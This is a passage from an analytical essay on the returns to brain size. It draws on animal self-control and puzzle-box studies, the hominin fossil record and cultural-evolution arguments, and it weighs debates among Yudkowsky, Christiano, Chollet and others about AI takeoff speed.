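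Capuchin monkeys have a higher EQ than gorillas but lower cognitive ability, as *A Comparative Perspective on the Cerebello-Cerebral System* notes. This may be partly because EQ corrects too much for body size. *A farewell to EQ* compares males and females in primate species where the males are much larger, and assumes that the sexes are equally intelligent. Within these species, brain mass rises with only about the 0.27th power of body mass. At that rate, an animal ten times as heavy as another would need a brain 1.9 times as large to be equally intelligent, rather than 4.6 times as large, as Jerison's formula implies.

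The choice of exponent makes a large difference for elephants, which weigh about 70 times as much as humans. By Jerison's formula, an elephant would need a brain of about 26 kg to match a human. With an exponent of 0.27 it would need a brain of 4.7 kg, and the elephant in the table has one of 4.6 kg. That exponent comes from primates, and an elephant is far outside the range of the data, so the close match doesn't show that elephants are as intelligent as people. But the calculation does show that a body-size correction can't settle much when its exponent is so uncertain.

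Deaner accepted that some correction was probably necessary. Without one, he said, elephants and whales would have to be more intelligent than humans, which he found hard to imagine. His judgement is reasonable, but he used it to adjust the measure, so the adjusted measure can't then serve as evidence for it.

### Tests of self-control

In the largest single experiment, MacLean and colleagues (2014) gathered results from 567 animals of 36 species on the same two tests of self-control. *The comparative science of "self-control"* explains the procedures. In the "A-not-B" task, an animal repeatedly finds food in one place, then watches someone move it to another and has to search in the new place. In the "cylinder" task, the animal first learns to take food from the open end of an opaque tube. The experimenters then replace the tube with a transparent one, and the animal has to go round to the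 end again instead of reaching straight for the food it can see.

Absolute brain volume was the best predictor of success, better than brain volume relative to body size. This seemed to extend Deaner's result well beyond primates. Among primates, species with a more varied diet also did better, but social group size made no difference.

Birds soon complicated the link between absolute brain size and performance. *Ravens, New Caledonian crows and jackdaws parallel great apes in motor self-regulation*, published in 2016, reported that these birds matched great apes on the cylinder task despite having much smaller brains. Chappell (2016), in *Bird brains*, pointed out that absolute brain size still predicted performance among birds, though not between birds and primates. Neuron counts may explain this, because a raven has far more neurons per gram of brain than a great ape does.

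Parrots did markedly worse than crows on the cylinder task, although their brains have as many pallial neurons or more. *Are parrots poor at motor self-regulation*, from 2017, suggests that either the number of neurons doesn't always predict motor self-regulation or the cylinder task doesn't measure it well. The second explanation is at least plausible, because parrots can wait a long time for a better reward, which requires more self-control than going round a tube. Great tits also fit the pattern badly. *High level of self-control ability in a small passerine bird* found that they did very well on the task despite their tiny brains.

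The A-not-B task has a similar weakness. Sarah Jelbert and colleagues suspected that many animals fail it because they don't follow the movements of a human hand. In *Does absolute brain size really predict self-control?* (2016), they trained New Caledonian crows to track food that a person moved, and those crows were more likely to pass than crows trained on an unrelated task. Apes and monkeys may have an advantage on this test because the experimenter is a primate.

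A 2025 re-analysis, *Self-control has a social role in primates, but not in other mammals*, narrows the result further. Only monkeys and apes did better on the A-not-B task than they would have by choosing at random among three cups. They were also the only group in which brain size was significantly linked to score. Chance alone would produce a link that strong less than 1 per cent of the time. For other mammals the figure was 71 per cent, so the data show no sign of a link.

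The lack of a link outside monkeys and apes is weaker evidence than it appears, because the re-analysis compares only six species of lemurs and their relatives, three birds and one rodent. With so few species, even a real relationship would be hard to detect. If most of them also failed because they couldn't follow the hand, their scores are a poor measure of their self-control. The re-analysis does weaken the claim that a single relationship between brain size and self-control holds across mammals and birds.

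### Puzzle boxes and new ways to feed

An experiment with carnivores had a different result for body size. Benson-Amram and colleagues (2016) presented 140 zoo animals from 39 species with steel mesh boxes that had food inside and were scaled to the animals' size. *Inhibitory control tests in non-human animals* lists this experiment among the evidence for a link. Forty-nine individuals from 23 species opened a box, and the successful ones became faster with practice, which suggests that they were learning and not just using force.

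Species with large brains for their body mass did better. Species with larger absolute brain volume alone also tended to do better, but the trend was too weak to rule out chance. The effect of relative size was modest. Adding brain volume and body mass to the other predictors improved a standard score of the model's fit by 3.2 points, and the team treated anything below 2 as no difference. When the analysis used only each animal's first three trials, the result fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

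The relationship is loose across families. Bears and members of the dog family had almost identical brain sizes relative to their bodies, but 9 of 13 bears opened the box, compared with 6 of 25 in the dog family. Neuron counts don't explain the difference either. Herculano-Houzel's group found about 530 million cortical neurons in a dog and about 250 million in a brown bear, roughly as many as in a cat. Strength, patience or interest in the box might explain the bears' success, although the experiment controlled for how long each animal worked and how dexterous its species was.

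Ornithologists publish notes when they see a bird eat something new or use a new technique to get food, and researchers count these notes to get an innovation rate for each species without laboratory tests. *Brains, innovations, tools and cultural transmission* reports that innovation rate in birds correlates with brain size corrected for body size. It doesn't correlate with absolute brain size, because ostriches, emus and turkeys have fairly large brains but few recorded innovations.

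Using neuron estimates for 111 species, Sol and colleagues (2022) found in *Neuron numbers link innovativeness with both absolute and relative brain size in birds* that birds with more neurons in the pallium innovate more. These birds tend to have brains that are large both in absolute terms and relative to their bodies, which would explain why each measure had been predictive in some studies. *Recent developments in parrot cognition* presents this as the current state of the evidence.

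Innovation rates are biased because ornithologists watch some species more than others. *Problem-solving skills are predicted by technical innovations in the wild* (2024) corrects for this using the number of articles about each species, and checks the rates against experiments with captive songbirds. Species that had invented more feeding techniques in the wild were better at solving problems in captivity, but species that had only eaten more new foods were not. Both absolute and relative brain size predicted success, and the results held after the team corrected for the number of tests it had run.

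Other data show almost no relationship between brain size and innovation. *Behavioral innovation promotes alien bird invasions* compares the two across 144 bird species that people have introduced outside their natural range. The correlations between brain size and three measures of innovation were −0.046, −0.085 and −0.005, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. These are simple correlations across very different birds, where brain size should be least informative because it ignores differences in neuron density. Even so, a strong general effect of brain size should have produced some noticeable correlation across 144 species.

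Emus and their relatives have also proved more capable than their reputation suggests. *Palaeognath birds innovate to solve a novel foraging problem* (2025) describes successes in these birds, which have some of the smallest brains for their body size of any birds. Few innovations had been seen in the wild, perhaps partly because nobody had given them a suitable problem.

### Whether the tests measure intelligence

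All these studies assume that success at a task reveals something about intelligence. The psychologist Euan Macphail thought that nobody had shown this. In *Brain and Intelligence in Vertebrates* (1982), he proposed as a null hypothesis that non-human vertebrates do not differ in intelligence. He accepted that a monkey beats a goldfish at many tasks, but argued that the goldfish may see the apparatus differently, want the reward less or lack a suitable way to respond. He thought researchers must rule out all such causes before they attribute the failure to intelligence.

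If Macphail was right, returns to hardware among animals would be close to zero from fish to elephants, and Davis's worry would be well founded. Some evidence fits the hypothesis surprisingly well. In *Pigeons on par with primates in numerical competence* (2011), Damian Scarf and colleagues trained pigeons to peck at pictures in order of the number of objects in them, from one to three. The birds could then order pictures with up to nine objects, as rhesus monkeys had done in an earlier experiment. Ravens have 17 times as many pallial neurons as pigeons, and monkeys have even more.

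But no single experiment can refute the null hypothesis, because some other feature of the task might always have disadvantaged the animal that failed. A better approach is to use many tasks that make different demands. If species fail because of handicaps like poor eyesight or a dislike of the apparatus, their rankings should change from task to task. Deaner found that the rankings of primates mostly stayed the same.

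*The evolution of general intelligence* (Burkart, Schubiger and van Schaik, 2017) reviewed this kind of evidence. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, a pattern psychologists summarise in a general factor called *g*. The review found good evidence for a similar factor in rodents and primates, and less in other animals. It also warned that a common factor need not be reasoning ability, because a bold or well-motivated animal might do better on every test.

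*The Comparative Psychology of Intelligence*, a response to Macphail some thirty years after his main papers, draws on work with parrots and crows to show that complex thinking doesn't require a mammal's brain. *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* (2020) tested eight hand-raised ravens on tasks designed for primates. From four months of age, the ravens did about as well as adult chimpanzees and orang-utans. However, they had grown up around people, which may help a lot when a person runs the test.

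The measurement problem is therefore real, but less complete than Davis suggested. A rough measure now ranks primate genera fairly consistently across many tasks. A few tests have been given to both primates and crows, though some of them probably favour one group. No test or set of tests gives comparable scores for a mouse, a raven and an elephant.

### Ancestry, body size and ecology

Even with a perfect test, species would be hard to compare because evolution changes many traits at once. Related species also resemble each other because they inherited the same traits. If all great apes have large brains and do well on tests, that may count as four or five independent observations or only one, since their common ancestor had both traits. Biologists account for this by including the family tree in their statistics. In the carnivore experiment, a measure of how strongly relatives resembled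 each other was around 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the 39 species provided much less information than 39 unrelated species would have.

Body size raises a similar difficulty. *Whatever you want* reports that body size accounts for more than 90 per cent of the differences in brain size between primates. Large primates also live longer, and Deaner's colleague Carel van Schaik suggested that a long life makes intelligence more worthwhile. So if gorillas do better than marmosets, the cause might be their brains, their slower development or the greater experience of the gorillas tested. Correcting for body size also leaves so little variation in brain size that small errors in either measurement can change the result.

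*Whatever you want* shows how fragile such results are. It takes six common explanations for why some primates have large brains, including diet and social life, and fits a model with every combination of them. Which explanation appears correct depends on which others are in the model. The paper doesn't directly address whether animals with larger brains are more intelligent, but researchers studying that question use the same kinds of data and face the same choices.

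Relative brain size can also change while the brain stays the same size. *Why big brains?* cites evidence that brain size in carnivores lags behind body size over evolutionary time. If a species shrinks quickly, its encephalization quotient (EQ) rises even though it has gained no neurons. The lag doesn't seem to occur in primates, which may be one reason absolute brain size predicts intelligence better in primates and relative size predicts it better in carnivores.

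Larger brains are also organised differently. *The evolution of quantitative sensitivity* describes the idea that growth pushes neurons apart, so a large brain has to divide into more specialised parts that work more independently. If so, a correlation between brain size and performance would include the effect of this reorganisation. *NSF Workshop Report*, a 2025 review of research on intelligent behaviour in animals, notes that the pallium in bird brains has dense clusters of neurons where mammals have layers, but that the circuits in both appear to work in similar ways.

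### Slope and ceiling

Within groups of similar animals, larger brains usually go with better performance. The evidence is best for monkeys and apes, reasonably good for songbirds and weaker for carnivores. Between distant groups, brain mass predicts performance badly. The number of neurons in the cortex or pallium predicts it better but is still unreliable, and parrots, bears and pilot whales fit this pattern poorly. If the tests measure intelligence at all, this evidence is enough to reject the idea that hardware makes no difference in animals. It also supports Davis to a limited extent, because a brain the size of an elephant's does not guarantee better performance.

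The slope of the relationship between brain size and test scores is much less certain than its direction. A typical analysis relates the score to the logarithm of brain size, which assumes that each doubling of the brain adds the same amount to the score. Chess programs show a similar pattern of diminishing returns, but here the analyst chose the shape in advance, mainly because it is convenient when brains range from less than a gram to several kilograms. Like chess ratings, the scores also have no natural unit, so an ape that passes 90 per cent of trials need not be one and a half times as intelligent as a monkey that passes 60 per cent. The elasticities for neurons are well measured, but they describe how much hardware a larger brain contains, not how much intelligence that hardware produces.

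Some of the tests can't reveal a ceiling on intelligence because they have a maximum score. Ravens succeeded on every trial of the cylinder task, so a more intelligent animal couldn't have scored higher. If scores levelled off at the maximum, that would show only that the task was too easy. To find a ceiling on intelligence itself, researchers would need several species with more of the relevant hardware than humans and brains organised similarly enough for a fair comparison. They would also need tests hard enough to distinguish between those species.

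No known species provides good evidence on whether intelligence would keep increasing with brain size beyond the human level. Humans rank first on some measures, such as encephalization quotient (EQ), and elephants and whales rank above them on others. But most of an elephant's extra neurons are in the cerebellum, and nobody has found a way to test the intelligence of pilot whales, which have 37 billion cortical neurons. Even if pilot whales turned out to be less intelligent than humans, a human brain with twice as many cortical neurons might still be more intelligent, because the result would prove only that the number of these neurons isn't enough by itself.

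## The growth of the brain in human evolution

Human evolution allows a closer comparison than the one between mice, ravens and elephants because it concerns a single group of related species. These are the hominins, the species on the human side of the split from chimpanzees, and their brains more than tripled in size. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, used this history to argue that increases in brain size remained advantageous up to the human size.

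### Yudkowsky's argument from a costly organ

Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, starts from the fact that the human brain uses about 20 per cent of the body's energy, which the immune system or the muscles could use instead. He argues that in a species close to evolutionary equilibrium, a little extra energy should add about the same number of surviving offspring wherever the body uses it. If it added more when used by the immune system than by the brain, individuals with slightly smaller brains and stronger immune systems would leave more descendants.

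If a mutation let the brain do the same thinking with 19 per cent of the body's energy, the brain could shrink and do the same work with less energy, or it could stay large and do more. It should shrink if extra neurons add very little thinking, or if extra thinking adds very little fitness, as with a hunter who can already outwit any deer. Hominin brains grew instead, so Yudkowsky concludes that larger brains significantly improved cognition and that better cognition significantly improved fitness. A similar effect in economics is the Jevons paradox, in which more efficient lamps lead people to spend more on lighting.

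He thinks most of the difference between humans and chimpanzees lies in the brain's algorithms, because evolution can enlarge an organ in much less time than the human brain took to grow. He therefore says that we can learn very little from the record about returns to size when the algorithms stay the same. His main lesson is that human intelligence did not require an exponential increase in hardware, since five million years of evolution made the brain only about four times as large.

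A small model helps to test the inference. Let H be brain size, a the quality of the brain's algorithms, v the value of cognition for survival and reproduction, and c the cost of each unit of brain tissue. Cognitive performance is aH^e, where e is its elasticity with respect to brain size and lies between 0 and 1. The net benefit of a brain is then vaH^e − cH, and the best size is

H = (e·v·a/c)^(1/(1 − e))

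Brains grow if algorithms improve, cognition becomes more valuable, or brain tissue becomes less burdensome. The table shows how much va/c must rise for the optimal brain size to quadruple.

| Returns to brain size | Rise in va/c needed |
|---|---|
| e = 0.9 | 15 per cent |
| e = 0.5 | 2-fold |
| e = 0.1 | 3.5-fold |
| Logarithmic | 4-fold |

In the logarithmic case, the benefit is v·ln(aH) and the best size is v/c, so better algorithms don't change it. But the brain still quadruples if cognition becomes four times as valuable or brain tissue a quarter as burdensome. Brain growth therefore rules out a ceiling well below the human size but is compatible with the logarithmic returns that Felten and Thorstad describe. To rule those out, Yudkowsky would need to show that better algorithms, not changes in v or c, caused the growth.

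### The fossil series

Anthropologists estimate the size of an extinct species' brain from the space inside its skull. The averages below are approximate, and some are based on very few skulls. A chimpanzee's brain is about 390 cm³.

| Species | Approximate dates | Brain volume |
|---|---|---|
| *Sahelanthropus tchadensis* | 7 million years ago | 370 cm³ |
| *Australopithecus afarensis* | 3.9–2.9 million years ago | 450 cm³ |
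| *Homo habilis* | 2.4–1.6 million years ago | 600 cm³ |
| Early *Homo erectus* | 1.9–1.4 million years ago | 800 cm³ |
| Later *Homo erectus* | 800,000–100,000 years ago | 1,050 cm³ |
| *Homo heidelbergensis* | 700,000–200,000 years ago | 1,250 cm³ |
| Neanderthals | 400,000–40,000 years ago | 1,450 cm³ |
| *Homo sapiens* | 300,000 years ago to the present | 1,350 cm³ today |
| *Homo naledi* | 335,000–236,000 years ago | 465–610 cm³ |
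| *Homo floresiensis* | 100,000–60,000 years ago | 426 cm³ |

Brain volume grew very little for the first three or four million years, then much faster. Yudkowsky describes the later trend as linear or moderately faster than linear. Whether it accelerated depends partly on the scale, as it did with chess ratings. Using the middle of each date range, volume rose by about 200 cm³ per million years between *Australopithecus afarensis* and early *Homo erectus*, and by about 375 cm³ per million years between early *Homo erectus* and *Homo heidelbergensis*. The percentage rates are much closer, at about 39 and 45 per cent per million years. Some of the earlier increase also accompanied an increase in body size, since *Homo erectus* was considerably heavier than *Australopithecus*.

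The first premise, that hominin brains grew, correctly describes the main trend. Thomas Püschel and colleagues reported in 2024 that much of the increase in relative brain size happened gradually within species rather than in jumps between species. This fits Yudkowsky's picture of steady selection.

### Other reasons for the growth

Selection on the brain may have strengthened. Stone tools, hunting in groups and life among clever rivals would all have made cognition more valuable, which raises v in the model. Yudkowsky accepts that this probably happened, since the more hominins did with their brains, the more their competition with one another would have depended on brains. But he denies, for two reasons, that stronger selection could hide sharply falling returns.

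His first reason comes from population genetics. In a population of size N, a mutation that raises fitness by a small fraction s has a probability of about 2s of spreading to everyone, and takes about 2 ln(N)/s generations to do so. If N is 10,000 and a generation lasts 25 years, a mutation with a 1 per cent advantage has a 2 per cent chance of spreading and takes about 46,000 years. With a 0.1 per cent advantage, the chance is 0.2 per cent and the time about 460,000 years. So if successive improvements to the brain had brought ever smaller advantages, its evolution would have become extremely slow.

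This puts a lower limit on gains in fitness but not on gains in cognition, because each mutation could have added less cognition than the last while each unit of cognition became more valuable. Yudkowsky mentions one way this could happen, runaway sexual selection, where everyone tries to mate with whoever seems slightly cleverer. He thinks avoiding his conclusion requires a "baroque" reading of the record, but the assumption that cognition became more valuable is not exotic, and he makes it himself.

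The second reason is that one species now dominates. Yudkowsky argues that if returns fell sharply, the leader should have close competitors, just as millions of species are poisonous and none is far ahead of the rest. But humans did have close competitors. Neanderthals and their close relatives in Asia, the Denisovans, were still alive 50,000 years ago. The gap between humans and other animals looks so wide today partly because the species in between are extinct.

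Brain tissue may also have become less of a burden to support. In the model with e at 0.5, halving that burden is enough to quadruple the brain. Leslie Aiello and Peter Wheeler proposed in 1995 that a richer diet let hominins manage with smaller guts, which freed energy for the brain. A 2011 study of 100 mammal species found no general trade-off between gut size and brain size, which counts against their proposal. Richard Wrangham, a primatologist at Harvard, gives the main role to cooking, which makes food yield more energy and easier to digest. But the oldest widely accepted traces of controlled fire are about a million years old, and brains were growing long before that. Herman Pontzer and his colleagues found in 2016 that people use about 400 kilocalories a day more than chimpanzees after adjusting for body size. Humans evidently found more energy somewhere, and this makes a large brain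 easier to support.

The brain's organisation changed along with its size, though not always at the same time. Endocasts, casts of the inside of a skull, preserve a faint impression of the brain's surface. Marcia Ponce de León and colleagues concluded from endocasts in 2021 that the earliest members of the genus *Homo* still had ape-like frontal lobes, and that a more human arrangement appeared only between 1.7 and 1.5 million years ago. *Homo sapiens* had modern-sized brains by 300,000 years ago, but these became rounded gradually, reaching their modern shape only within the last 100,000 years or so.

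Yudkowsky says that human brains look mostly like scaled-up chimpanzee brains, and Herculano-Houzel's neuron counts fit this. But endocasts, which are casts of the inside of fossil skulls, show almost nothing about how the brain was wired. Estimating the returns to hardware requires separating the effect of more tissue from the effect of better-organised tissue, and the fossils don't provide enough information to do that.

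### Small brains and shrinking brains

*Homo floresiensis* lived on the Indonesian island of Flores and stood a little over a metre tall. Its brain was no larger than a chimpanzee's, but it made stone tools. Many anthropologists think it descended from *Homo erectus*, in which case its brain shrank by half or more. If it descended from a smaller-brained ancestor instead, its brain stayed small for well over a million years while those of its relatives grew.

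Both histories are compatible with Yudkowsky's reasoning about the drawbacks of large brains, since a large brain may not have been worth its energy on an island with little food and few predators. They are harder to reconcile with the idea that hominins gained from larger brains everywhere. *Homo floresiensis* also weakens the link between brain size and simple technology, though its tools were basic and don't show how it would have coped with harder tasks.

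*Homo naledi* is a harder case because it lived on the African mainland at about the same time as early *Homo sapiens*. Its brain was between a third and a half the size of a modern human's, though an endocast shows some human-like features in the frontal lobe. Lee Berger, whose team discovered the species, argues that it carried its dead deep into a cave and buried them, but many archaeologists consider the evidence for burial inadequate. If Berger is right, a small brain can support behaviour that most researchers had thought required a much larger one, and organisation matters more than size. Even if he is wrong, a small-brained hominin survived until at least 236,000 years ago on a continent where its relatives had brains more than twice as large.

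The human brain may have shrunk more recently. Its average volume, estimated from skulls, was 1,450 cm³ or more in the last ice age, compared with about 1,350 cm³ today. Jeremy DeSilva and his colleagues analysed nearly a thousand skulls in 2021 and dated the decline to about 3,000 years ago. They suggested that people in complex societies could rely on one another's knowledge and so needed smaller brains. Brian Villmoare and Mark Grabowski re-examined the data in 2022 and found no such decline. They pointed out that more than half the skulls came from the last century and very few from around the time of the proposed decline. DeSilva's group replied that brains have shrunk, and that the open questions are when and why. Any shrinkage may be partly due to bodies becoming smaller since the ice age.

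Yudkowsky allows in a footnote that brains may have shrunk. He writes that this need not have made people less intelligent, because more efficient brains can do the same work with less tissue. But he also argues that brain growth is evidence of good returns, and by the same reasoning shrinkage would imply that returns had levelled off, either from tissue to cognition or from cognition to fitness.

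### Earlier growth and the niche for large brains

Bostrom wrote that a fairly small increase in brain size and complexity gave humans a spectacular gain in power. Davis replied that the much larger increase before humans appeared had no such effect. Brain weights support his point. A chimpanzee's brain is almost a thousand times as heavy as a mouse's, but chimpanzees have no more control over the planet than mice. The later increase to human brain size was less than fourfold, and farming, cities and spacecraft followed.

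His point applies within the human line as well. Brains grew by roughly half between early *Homo erectus* and *Homo heidelbergensis*, while the hand axe remained a standard tool for more than a million years and was refined only gradually. Then, with brains already at their modern size, people went from stone tools to landing on the Moon. A plot of power against brain size is nearly flat for almost its whole length and nearly vertical at the end, so it gives no basis for predicting what the next doubling of brain size would do.

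But Davis's examples concern power, and Carl Shulman, a researcher who advises the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, explains why power might lag behind intelligence. A large brain helps an animal only if the animal lives long enough to fill it with useful knowledge. Suppose a small mammal has a 50 per cent chance of dying every three months. Its chance of surviving a 30-month childhood is then about one in a thousand, so it does better to breed early with a small brain. Whales are large and safe, but without hands they have fewer ways to use what they learn.

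In Shulman's account, hominins entered a niche where these obstacles were small and the benefits of a bigger brain kept growing. They were large and long-lived, and they had companions to learn from. Each advance in language or technology made a bigger brain, a longer childhood and a stronger urge to copy others more useful, which led to further advances. Growth stopped when the disadvantages came to equal the benefits, because a hunter who spends less energy on thinking has more left to survive a famine or an infection. Selection also has to remove harmful new mutations in every generation. If malaria kills more people than slightly lower intelligence does, selection removes mutations that affect malaria resistance before those that slightly affect intelligence.

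This is a plausible explanation of why human-sized brains are so rare, and it doesn't assume that large brains are poor at thinking. Shulman adds that the constraints that held other animals back don't apply to AI developers, so they would not hold back larger neural networks. But his account also makes brain growth weaker evidence of high cognitive returns to brain tissue. If the niche made each unit of cognition more valuable, then v was rising throughout, and brains would have grown even with strongly diminishing returns to tissue.

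### What evolution was selecting for

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, took the argument about selection further in *Takeoff speeds* (2018). He was responding to the common argument that AI systems might suddenly leap ahead because humans pulled away from chimpanzees very quickly. Christiano replied that evolution had not been selecting chimpanzees for making technology, doing science or building a culture, so these abilities improved only as a by-product of other changes. It would therefore be unsurprising if a simple change to a chimpanzee made it far better at them. Quantities that nobody is optimising often change abruptly. AI developers do optimise for usefulness, so Christiano expects it to rise more smoothly.

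The AI researcher Richard Ngo assessed this reply in *Continuing the takeoffs debate* (2020). He asked why no other animal has acquired language and teaching, and gave rough probabilities to three possible main reasons:

- **Culture is not useful to less intelligent animals (40 per cent).** A skill that each learner copies correctly 90 per cent of the time passes down a chain of about ten learners on average before it is lost. At 95 per cent the chain is twice as long. A small gain in general ability could thus make culture suddenly worthwhile.
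- **Selection did not favour it directly (45 per cent).** A speaker needs a listener, and the listener has to trust the speaker, so the first animal with a gift for language gains little. This is Christiano's explanation. Ngo objects that other cooperative behaviour has overcome such problems, for instance by starting among relatives.
- **It is too complex (15 per cent).** An infant's ability to learn language may depend on other sophisticated abilities that chimpanzees lack.

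Ngo also doubted that AI developers would avoid evolution's mistakes. After a 1969 book criticized neural networks, researchers neglected them for years, so people too can overlook a simple and powerful idea for a long time.

When Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) debated the essay, Yudkowsky argued that what evolution was selecting for doesn't matter very much. He said that chimpanzees have at least 95 per cent of the human "brain tech" but not 10 per cent of the human effect on the world. Natural selection can add only a limited number of genes in a few million years, so he concluded that some small set of changes must be enough to turn a mind suited to a chimpanzee's life into one that can also do nuclear physics, whether or not evolution was selecting for physics.

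Yudkowsky seems right that such changes exist, and Christiano's argument also assumes they do. They disagree about whether AI developers will find a comparable change suddenly or reach it through many useful intermediate steps. Neither position depends on how much of the change was due to brain size. But Christiano's premise weakens brain growth as evidence about machines, because if selection favored something other than technological ability, we can't infer from the brain's growth how much technological ability the extra tissue produced.

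### Culture as a rival explanation

Joseph Henrich, an anthropologist at Harvard, argues in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015) that humans owe their dominance mainly to knowledge that accumulates over generations, and much less to individual cleverness. *The cultural evolution of technology*, which he wrote with Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson, gives an example. The Central Inuit of the Canadian Arctic survived winters of about 25 degrees below zero with carefully cut caribou-skin clothing, snow houses that stayed at around 10 degrees, and carved soapstone lamps that burned seal fat. The clothing alone required skill in curing hides, making needles and thread, and designing and stitching the garments. When Sir John Franklin's naval expedition became trapped in the same region in the 1840s, all 129 men died. Their brains were as large as those of the Inuit, but they lacked the Inuit's knowledge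 of how to survive there.

Culture can also be lost. Shulman and Henrich both point to Tasmania, where a small population cut off from the Australian mainland appears to have lost some of its earlier techniques. If the few people who know a skill die before they teach it, the skill disappears. A large, connected population invents more techniques and is less likely to lose them, even if its members are no cleverer.

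François Chollet applied this idea to AI in his 2017 essay *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*. He argued that most human intelligence lies outside the brain, in language, books, tools and institutions. A gifted person born 10,000 years ago would have learned only one language and never learned to read, and "a smart human raised in the jungle is but a hairless ape". Chollet inferred that improving a brain alone achieves little, because the surrounding civilisation limits what it can do. Civilisation has long been improving itself, and he thought its progress was roughly linear.

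In *Chimps, Humans, and AI* (2020), the philosopher Magnus Vinding makes the more limited and more defensible claim that humans have two abilities chimpanzees lack: symbolic language and technology that each generation builds on. He calls these "zero-to-one" differences because a species can go from having no science to having some only once. A later AI could improve physics but not introduce it, since humans already have it. Most of the step also took place among people whose brains were already modern, so anyone who compares a chimpanzee with a citizen of an industrial society is crediting brain tissue with the results of thousands of years of cultural growth.

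Vinding, in *When Machines Improve Machines*, adds that even great mental ability depends on the tools available. In a related essay, he imagines everyone waking up tomorrow with an IQ of 200. Cars would go no faster and power stations would produce no more energy. People might improve them more quickly, but many machines already run at 15 to 40 per cent of the maximum efficiency physics permits, so their efficiency could double at most once or twice.

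These arguments show that modern technology is a bad measure of the returns to a larger brain. Vinding also concludes that no comparable step lies ahead, which is less certain. Yudkowsky had already considered the argument in 2013. He accepted that sharing knowledge might be a threshold that humans crossed once, but asked how far past it they are. People communicate slowly, by speech and writing, and each child starts from nothing. Minds that could copy complete skills to one another might be as far beyond humans at sharing knowledge as humans are beyond chimpanzees. He also asked why the printing press had such large effects if speech and writing had already brought most of the gain.

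Culture can't replace the brain entirely either, as attempts to raise apes in human homes have shown. In 1931 the psychologists Winthrop and Luella Kellogg began raising a young chimpanzee named Gua alongside their infant son. Over nine months, Gua was ahead at first on some tasks but never learned to speak. The most successful language-trained ape, a bonobo named Kanzi, responded correctly to 72 per cent of 660 spoken requests in an experiment published in 1993, slightly better than a two-year-old girl, but the girl went on to learn far more than he did. Human culture gives an ape new abilities but not the full range of human ones, so something in the human brain must account for the difference. We can't tell from these cases whether it is size, organisation or both.

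### Apes and young children on the same tests

In 2007, Esther Herrmann and colleagues made a more direct comparison by giving the same tests to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orang-utans and 105 children aged about two and a half, who could talk but had not been to school. Some tests were about the physical world, such as tracking a hidden reward, judging quantities and using a tool. Others were social, such as copying a solution, following someone's gaze and understanding a gesture.

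| Tests | Children | Chimpanzees | Orang-utans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical | 68% | 68% | 59% |
| Social | 74% | 36% | 33% |

The children led only in the social tests, and by the widest margin in copying a demonstrated solution. If humans simply had more general intelligence than apes, the children should have led in both groups of tests. Herrmann's team concluded that humans have a specialised set of social skills that develop early and let children learn what their group knows.

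At two, the children's brains were already about four-fifths of their adult size and much larger than a chimpanzee's. The extra tissue gave them no visible advantage on the physical tests. But a two-year-old's brain is immature, and most of the apes were older and more experienced. The experimenters were also human, which may have helped the children, especially on the social tests. Older children would easily beat the apes on physical problems too, but they would have had years of teaching, so the comparison would no longer separate the effects of the brain from those of culture.

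The result supports the cultural account of how human abilities develop, but it doesn't explain how infants become so good at learning from others. That capacity may require a large brain. If it does, some of the benefit of a larger brain comes through culture, and Chollet separates the brain too sharply from its surroundings.

### Yudkowsky's reply to Chollet

Yudkowsky answered Chollet's essay point by point in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). He most often responded that Chollet's arguments would also prove that humans can't be much more intelligent than chimpanzees, since a chimpanzee is also part of a larger system and limited by its environment. Chollet argued that a brain with smarter parts would have more trouble coordinating them, and Yudkowsky replied that this difficulty had not stopped hominin brains from improving as they grew.

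He offered an evolutionary explanation for why children who grow up without human company don't develop normally. The visual part of the brain doesn't develop properly without light, because every ancestor grew up with light and there was no selection for brains that could develop in darkness. Human children have likewise always grown up among people. Their need for company doesn't mean that most of their intelligence is stored in other people, or that an engineer could not build a mind that needs less help.

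Yudkowsky also argued that one system could overtake what a whole civilisation has built up. People refined the game of Go over many centuries, passing on their knowledge through teachers and records of games. In 2017 AlphaGo Zero, a program by Google DeepMind, surpassed all of that knowledge after three days of playing against itself, without learning from human games. Yudkowsky saw no clear reason why the same could not happen with scientific reasoning.

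Yudkowsky's reply succeeds against the strong form of Chollet's claim. If surroundings alone limited intelligence, the chimpanzee Gua should have kept up with the Kelloggs' son. The Go example is weaker support, because the program could generate unlimited practice inside a computer and the winner can be determined from the game alone, whereas the Inuit gained much of their knowledge by trying things in the cold. The comparison with chimpanzees also assumes part of what is in dispute, because Chollet could accept that humans collectively far outperform chimpanzees and still attribute most of the gap to culture. Yudkowsky himself had written four years earlier that giving credit to one cause means taking it from the others.

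### Returns up to the human size and beyond it

Over two million years, as hominin brains grew to about 1,400 cm³, the benefits of larger brains repeatedly outweighed their heavy energy use. This is hard to explain if the added tissue contributed nothing to cognition, so a ceiling on the returns to brain size at the level of a chimpanzee or an early *Homo erectus* is very unlikely. The elasticity could still be anywhere from close to zero to nearly proportional, because nobody can separately measure how much algorithms improved, how much more valuable thinking became and how much the burden of brain tissue fell.

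The end of this growth is just as ambiguous. Brains reached their modern size by about 300,000 years ago and have not grown much since. Extra tissue may have stopped improving cognition. But in the model, the best brain size also stays constant once v, a and c stop changing, even if e is 0.9, which means that doubling the size of the brain would improve cognition by 87 per cent.

A wider head also makes birth more dangerous. Yudkowsky thinks this alone explains why nobody has a head three times the normal size, even if such a head would hold a superintelligence. He doubts that it sets the exact limit, since some people with unusually large heads were born without killing their mothers, and Neanderthals may have had larger brains than people today. He infers that selection for still larger brains has been weak in recent times. Weak selection could result from poor cognitive returns above the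 human size, from a lack of reproductive benefit in being cleverer, or from the extra food and added risk of death that a larger brain would have brought. Only the first would limit a machine's intelligence in the way Davis had in mind.

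## Brain size and intelligence among individuals of one species

Fossils can't be used to separate the effect of brain size from that of brain organisation. Comparing people comes closer to isolating the effect of size, because human brains differ in size but are organised in nearly the same way. Davis thought this comparison counted against Bostrom. He wrote that quantities such as brain size "certainly do not seem to be particularly related" to differences in intelligence between people. He cited no studies, although psychologists had published dozens by then, most of which had found a relationship, though a weak one.

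### How closely volume and test scores go together

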